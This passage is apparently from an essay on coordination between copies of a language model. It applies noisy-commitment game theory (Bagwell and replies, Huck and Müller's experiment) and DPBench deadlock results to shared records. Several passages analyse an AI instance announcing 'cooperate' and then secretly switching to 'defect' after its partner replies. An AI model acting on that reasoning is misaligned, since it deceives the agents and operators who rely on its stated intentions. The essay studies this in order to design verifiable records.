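Two selfish causal reasoners can't use this to cooperate in the points game. An instance that defects very close to the deadline gains a point, and the other will probably have no chance to respond. If both will defect in that last stretch, nothing deters them from defecting just before it, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the start. A disposition to reciprocate changes this. Suppose A has its last chance to revise, and B will get one more chance with probability k. Leaving "cooperate" in place then gives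 A an average of 2kr − 1 more points than switching to "defect", where r is the reciprocity rate. Even if r is 1, A gains by leaving "cooperate" in place only if B is more likely than not to get another chance to revise.

On the evidential view, even a draft that B is free to change is evidence of how B is disposed to choose. Suppose, as before, that A regards every value of their shared probability of cooperating as equally likely. If B's final choice is a fresh draw from the same probability, reading the draft "cooperate" should raise A's estimate that B will finally cooperate from 1/2 to 2/3. But the draft also acts like one earlier run of the model, so A's own cooperation, compared with defecting, now raises the chance of B's by only 1/4 instead of 1/3. An evidential A is therefore more confident that B will cooperate but has less reason to cooperate itself.

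How much a draft reveals also depends on why B wrote it. If B knows that A will read it, B has a reason to write "cooperate" whatever it intends. Because A shares B's weights, A can ask whether it would itself write such a draft and then defect. B's private notes would be better evidence than an entry addressed to A, but even good evidence doesn't commit B to a move. If the draft shows that B will probably cooperate whatever A does, an A that follows causal decision theory still gains a point by defecting.

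### How a small error can remove the first mover's advantage

Even an irrevocable act can fail to influence the reader if the record might be wrong. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argues that the slightest noise in observing the first move eliminates the first mover's advantage. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, sets out the payoffs of Bagwell's example. With more descriptive names for the moves, and the leader's payoff first, they are:

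| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pushes** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader refrains** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the players move simultaneously, the leader refrains from pushing, because that earns it 1 more point whatever the follower does. The follower therefore resists, and each gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's move, it yields to a push and otherwise resists. The leader then pushes and gets 5, so moving first is worth 1 point to the leader.

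Now suppose the record shows the wrong move 1% of the time. Then there is no equilibrium in which the leader is certain to push. In equilibrium, the follower's expectations are correct, so it would know that the leader pushes. If the record showed "refrained", the follower would conclude that the record was wrong and yield anyway. But then the leader would do better to refrain, because it would get 6 instead of 5.

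If the follower instead expects the leader to refrain, it treats "pushed" as an error and resists no matter what it reads. The leader then gets 4 by refraining and 3 by pushing, so it refrains. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies (those without randomness), and it has the same outcome as the simultaneous game. The argument holds even if the record is wrong only one time in a million.

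### Replies to Bagwell

The argument holds only if the follower is more confident that the leader will push than it is in the record, which requires near certainty when the record is reliable. In this game, the follower should yield if it thinks a push is more likely than not. Suppose the record is wrong 1% of the time and shows "refrained". A follower that was 90% sure of a push before reading the record is now only 8% sure, so it resists. One that was 99% sure is now 50% sure, so it has no reason to prefer either move. One that was 99.9% sure is still 91% sure, so it yields.

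Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) reply that there is no good reason to consider only pure strategies. According to Huck and Müller, their paper shows that under certain regularity conditions, games of this kind have an equilibrium with some randomness whose outcome approaches the full first-mover outcome as the noise disappears. In Bagwell's example with 1% noise, the leader pushes 99% of the time. The follower always yields when it reads "pushed" and about 49% of the time when it reads "refrained". The leader gets about 4.99 of the full 5 points. Turocy finds that such an equilibrium exists as long as the record is right at least three-quarters of the time.

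Besides Bagwell's equilibrium, there is another in which the leader pushes only 1% of the time. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the one that favours the leader. But according to *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014), Oechssler and Schlag (2000) found that almost every evolutionary and learning process they considered led to Bagwell's outcome instead. So we can't tell from the theory alone which equilibrium to expect.

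Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's own reply is stronger because it does not rely on choosing between equilibria. They point out that a follower who already knows what the leader will do learns nothing from the record, so it has no reason to heed it. But real players are almost never that certain, because they don't fully know each other's preferences, beliefs or rationality. As long as the record can change the follower's mind, the leader has a reason to influence what it shows.

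This reply applies well to language models because they usually sample their output. Suppose a leader that intends to push does so 95% of the time, and the record is wrong 1% of the time. A follower that reads "refrained" puts the chance of a push at 16%, so it resists. The leader averages 4.98 points when it pushes and 4.02 when it refrains, so it should try to push. The first mover keeps its advantage in this case because the record is wrong less often than the leader fails to act as it intended.

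Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction with economics students in Berlin, using a game with the same structure and payoffs from 0.80 to 6.40 German marks. In the noisy versions, each leader wrote a choice on a sticker inside an envelope and then drew one of 100 numbered chips. The number determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the opposite one on the outside. The follower had to respond before opening the envelope, and no two people played each other twice.

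| Wrong signals | Leaders who pushed, first round | Leaders who pushed, last round |
|---|---|---|
| None (5 rounds) | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% (5 rounds) | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% (5 rounds) | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10% (10 rounds) | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

With 10% noise, most leaders refrained in the first round, which is somewhat like Bagwell's prediction. With experience, most leaders pushed at both noise levels, because followers treated the signal as if it were the act and leaders learned to rely on that. In the noisy sessions, followers resisted after a "pushed" signal in only 16 of 212 cases (7.5%), compared with 10.4% of pushes when they could see the leader's move perfectly.

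The result is good evidence against Bagwell's prediction for experienced people in a simple game. It is weaker support for van Damme and Hurkens, because followers rarely saw a "refrained" signal they might have had reason to doubt. Language models could behave differently from the students, because a model that reasons at length about what its copy must have done may be more inclined to dismiss a surprising entry.

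### When looking has a cost

A small payoff penalty for reading the record can have the same effect as noise. In Bagwell's example, suppose the follower expects a push with probability x > 1/2. If it doesn't read the record, it yields and gets 3 − x on average. If it does, it can choose the better reply each time and gets an average of 4 − 2x before the penalty. Reading is therefore worth 1 − x, which is only 0.01 when x is 0.99 and nothing when the follower is certain of a push. But if the follower doesn't read the record, the leader has no reason to push.

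Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer describe how Várdy (2004) developed this argument for games with a finite number of actions. However small the cost, the first mover loses the whole advantage in every pure equilibrium, although a mixed equilibrium preserves it when the cost is low. Morgan and Várdy, whose work on the subject includes *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), obtain a stronger result for games in which players choose from a continuous range. Under certain conditions these games have no mixed equilibria, so even a small cost destroys the advantage in every equilibrium. In an experiment Morgan and Várdy published in 2004, the first mover kept the advantage when the cost was low but lost it when the cost was high.

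For a language model agent, reading the record takes a tool call, some tokens and a few seconds. A selfish causal B in the points game has no reason to read it, because it will defect whatever it finds. A B that wants to reciprocate may also skip the read if it is confident that its copy cooperated. An operator can avoid the problem by having a program put the record into B's context before B chooses. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer similarly conclude, in general terms, that the first mover keeps its advantage if the follower either can't avoid observing the move or has a reason to observe it.

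### Missing entries and wrong entries

A missing entry does less harm than a wrong one, because a reader that finds an entry can still trust it. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer give an example in which the follower sees the leader's move correctly with some probability and otherwise sees nothing. If the leader pushes and the follower yields, the leader gets 7. If the leader refrains, it gets 6 when the follower sees this and resists, and 10 when the follower sees nothing, assumes a push and yields. The leader therefore gains nothing on average by refraining as long as the follower sees the move at least 3/4 of the time.

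So the first mover keeps its full advantage even if up to a quarter of the entries go missing, and neither player needs to randomise. In Bagwell's example, a 1% chance of a wrong entry rules out a pure equilibrium that preserves this advantage, because the follower can dismiss an entry as an error. The follower can't do that if every entry that appears is correct.

We can use the points game to quantify the difference. A loses 1 point by cooperating and gains 2 points when B cooperates. Suppose B always follows the record, and let e now be the share of entries that fail.

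If a fraction e of entries go missing, A's choice affects B only in the remaining 1 − e of cases, so cooperating is worth 2(1 − e) − 1, or 1 − 2e, more than defecting. If a fraction e of entries are flipped instead, B cooperates with probability 1 − e when A cooperates and e when A defects. A's choice changes B's chance of cooperating by 1 − 2e, so cooperating is worth 2(1 − 2e) − 1, or 1 − 4e, more than defecting.

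| Share of entries that fail (e) | Gain from cooperating if they are missing | Gain from cooperating if they are flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

If A reasons causally, it should therefore cooperate when fewer than 1/2 of entries go missing or, if entries are flipped instead, when fewer than 1/4 are. A flip does twice the damage because it rewards defectors as well as denying cooperators their reward. If B cooperates only 90% of the time on reading "cooperate", and still always defects on reading "defect", the limits fall to about 0.44 and 0.22. The formula for missing entries also applies to races, with e in place of the blind-pair probability, q, because a race is one way for an entry to go missing.

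Bagwell's stronger result doesn't apply to this B because B acts on the record rather than on its own belief about what A did. If B reads "defect", it defects, even if it is almost sure that A cooperated. A's choice therefore always has some effect on B, and a small error reduces that effect only slightly.

The result can return if B wants to reciprocate A's actual move. Suppose B cooperates whenever it thinks A probably cooperated, and 10% of entries are flipped. If B believes that copies of its model cooperate 95% of the time, then after reading "defect" it still puts the chance that A cooperated at 68%. B therefore cooperates whichever move it reads, and a causal A that expects this should defect. If B started from 85%, reading "defect" would lower its estimate to 39%, and it would defect.

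If A and B are copies, B may be especially likely to wrongly dismiss a record that A defected, reasoning that it would have cooperated in A's place. An operator who wants A's move to count should instruct B to respond to the recorded move, or make the record more reliable than B's guess about A.

Another remedy is to turn wrong entries into missing ones. If the payment tool signs each report cryptographically, B can check the signatures and discard any altered report. When 30% of entries are altered at random, discarding them raises A's gain from cooperating from −0.2 to 0.4. A signature doesn't help if the tool itself reports the wrong move.

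Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, show that the size of an error can matter as well as its frequency. Bagwell's result requires that any signal could follow any move. In Greinecker et al.'s model, two firms choose quantities from a continuous range, and the signal is always close to the true quantity. A follower that sees a surprising signal can't dismiss it completely, because only a nearby quantity could have produced it. If the largest possible error is small enough, the leader gets almost the full first-mover payoff in every sequential equilibrium (one in which players also respond sensibly to events they didn't expect). A record that contains only the word "cooperate" or "defect" can't be slightly wrong, so this result doesn't protect the leader's advantage there.

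### How much stated intentions help

Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested announcements in DPBench, their dining philosophers benchmark, by letting the philosophers exchange messages before acting simultaneously. These are the results for five copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Rounds of messages before each action | Deadlock | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 30 |
| 1 | 86.7% | 30 |
| 3 | 0% | 20 |
| 5 | 5% | 20 |

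One round of messages made no detectable difference. Llama 4 Maverick deadlocked in 76.7% of episodes without messages and 93.3% with one round, though with 30 episodes each this could be chance. One round probably doesn't help because all the philosophers write their first messages at once, before reading anyone else's plan. They can then see that their plans clash, but have no second round in which to agree on who should change. Hasan and BusiReddyGari similarly suggest that three rounds gave the copies enough time to settle on different roles. When Gemini could remember the last three or five steps but not send messages, deadlock remained at 85% and 90%.

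With three rounds, Gemini did what it had announced 76.2% of the time. That figure covers one model in one condition, so it isn't a general rate for language models. Departing from an announcement also wasn't necessarily a failure, since a philosopher might have changed its plan for good reason after reading its neighbours' messages.

The philosophers also had little to gain by deceiving each other, whereas in the dilemma, A gains a point by announcing "cooperate" and then defecting. More rounds of messages can help instances find a plan that suits them both, but they don't remove this incentive.

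### A test for an observed move

An entry shows B an observed move if it meets three conditions:

- B read the entry before making its own choice.
- The entry matches what A did.
- A can no longer change its move without B finding out in time to respond.

The first condition fails if B acts on an old read. A log of what the server sent to B, and when, can reveal this.

B can't rely on the record to show what A did if the entry was written before A acted, was false, or was altered before B read it. If the record determines the points, the entry and the act can't differ. If the act happens elsewhere, it is safest for the tool that carries it out to write the entry, so that A never reports its own move.

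The third condition applies to A's move, which is not always the same as its entry. If the entry is itself the move, a write-once cell or an append-only log can make it final, provided that only A's first entry counts. If the entry reports a payment, the payment itself must be final. Altering the report after B has replied may mislead later readers, but it can't change what B knew when it chose.

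This test is less demanding than the strict view because A may revise its move as long as B can answer every revision, as under notify and repair. A notice comes too late if B has already irrevocably given up its point.

Accidental failures of the first two conditions can be tolerable if they are rare. An operator can estimate how often entries go unread or show the wrong move, and use 1 − 2e or 1 − 4e to check whether cooperating is still the better choice. But A decides when the third condition fails. If A can switch to "defect" unseen after B has replied, a selfish causal A will do so every time, so past instances that didn't change their entries are weak evidence of what this one will do.
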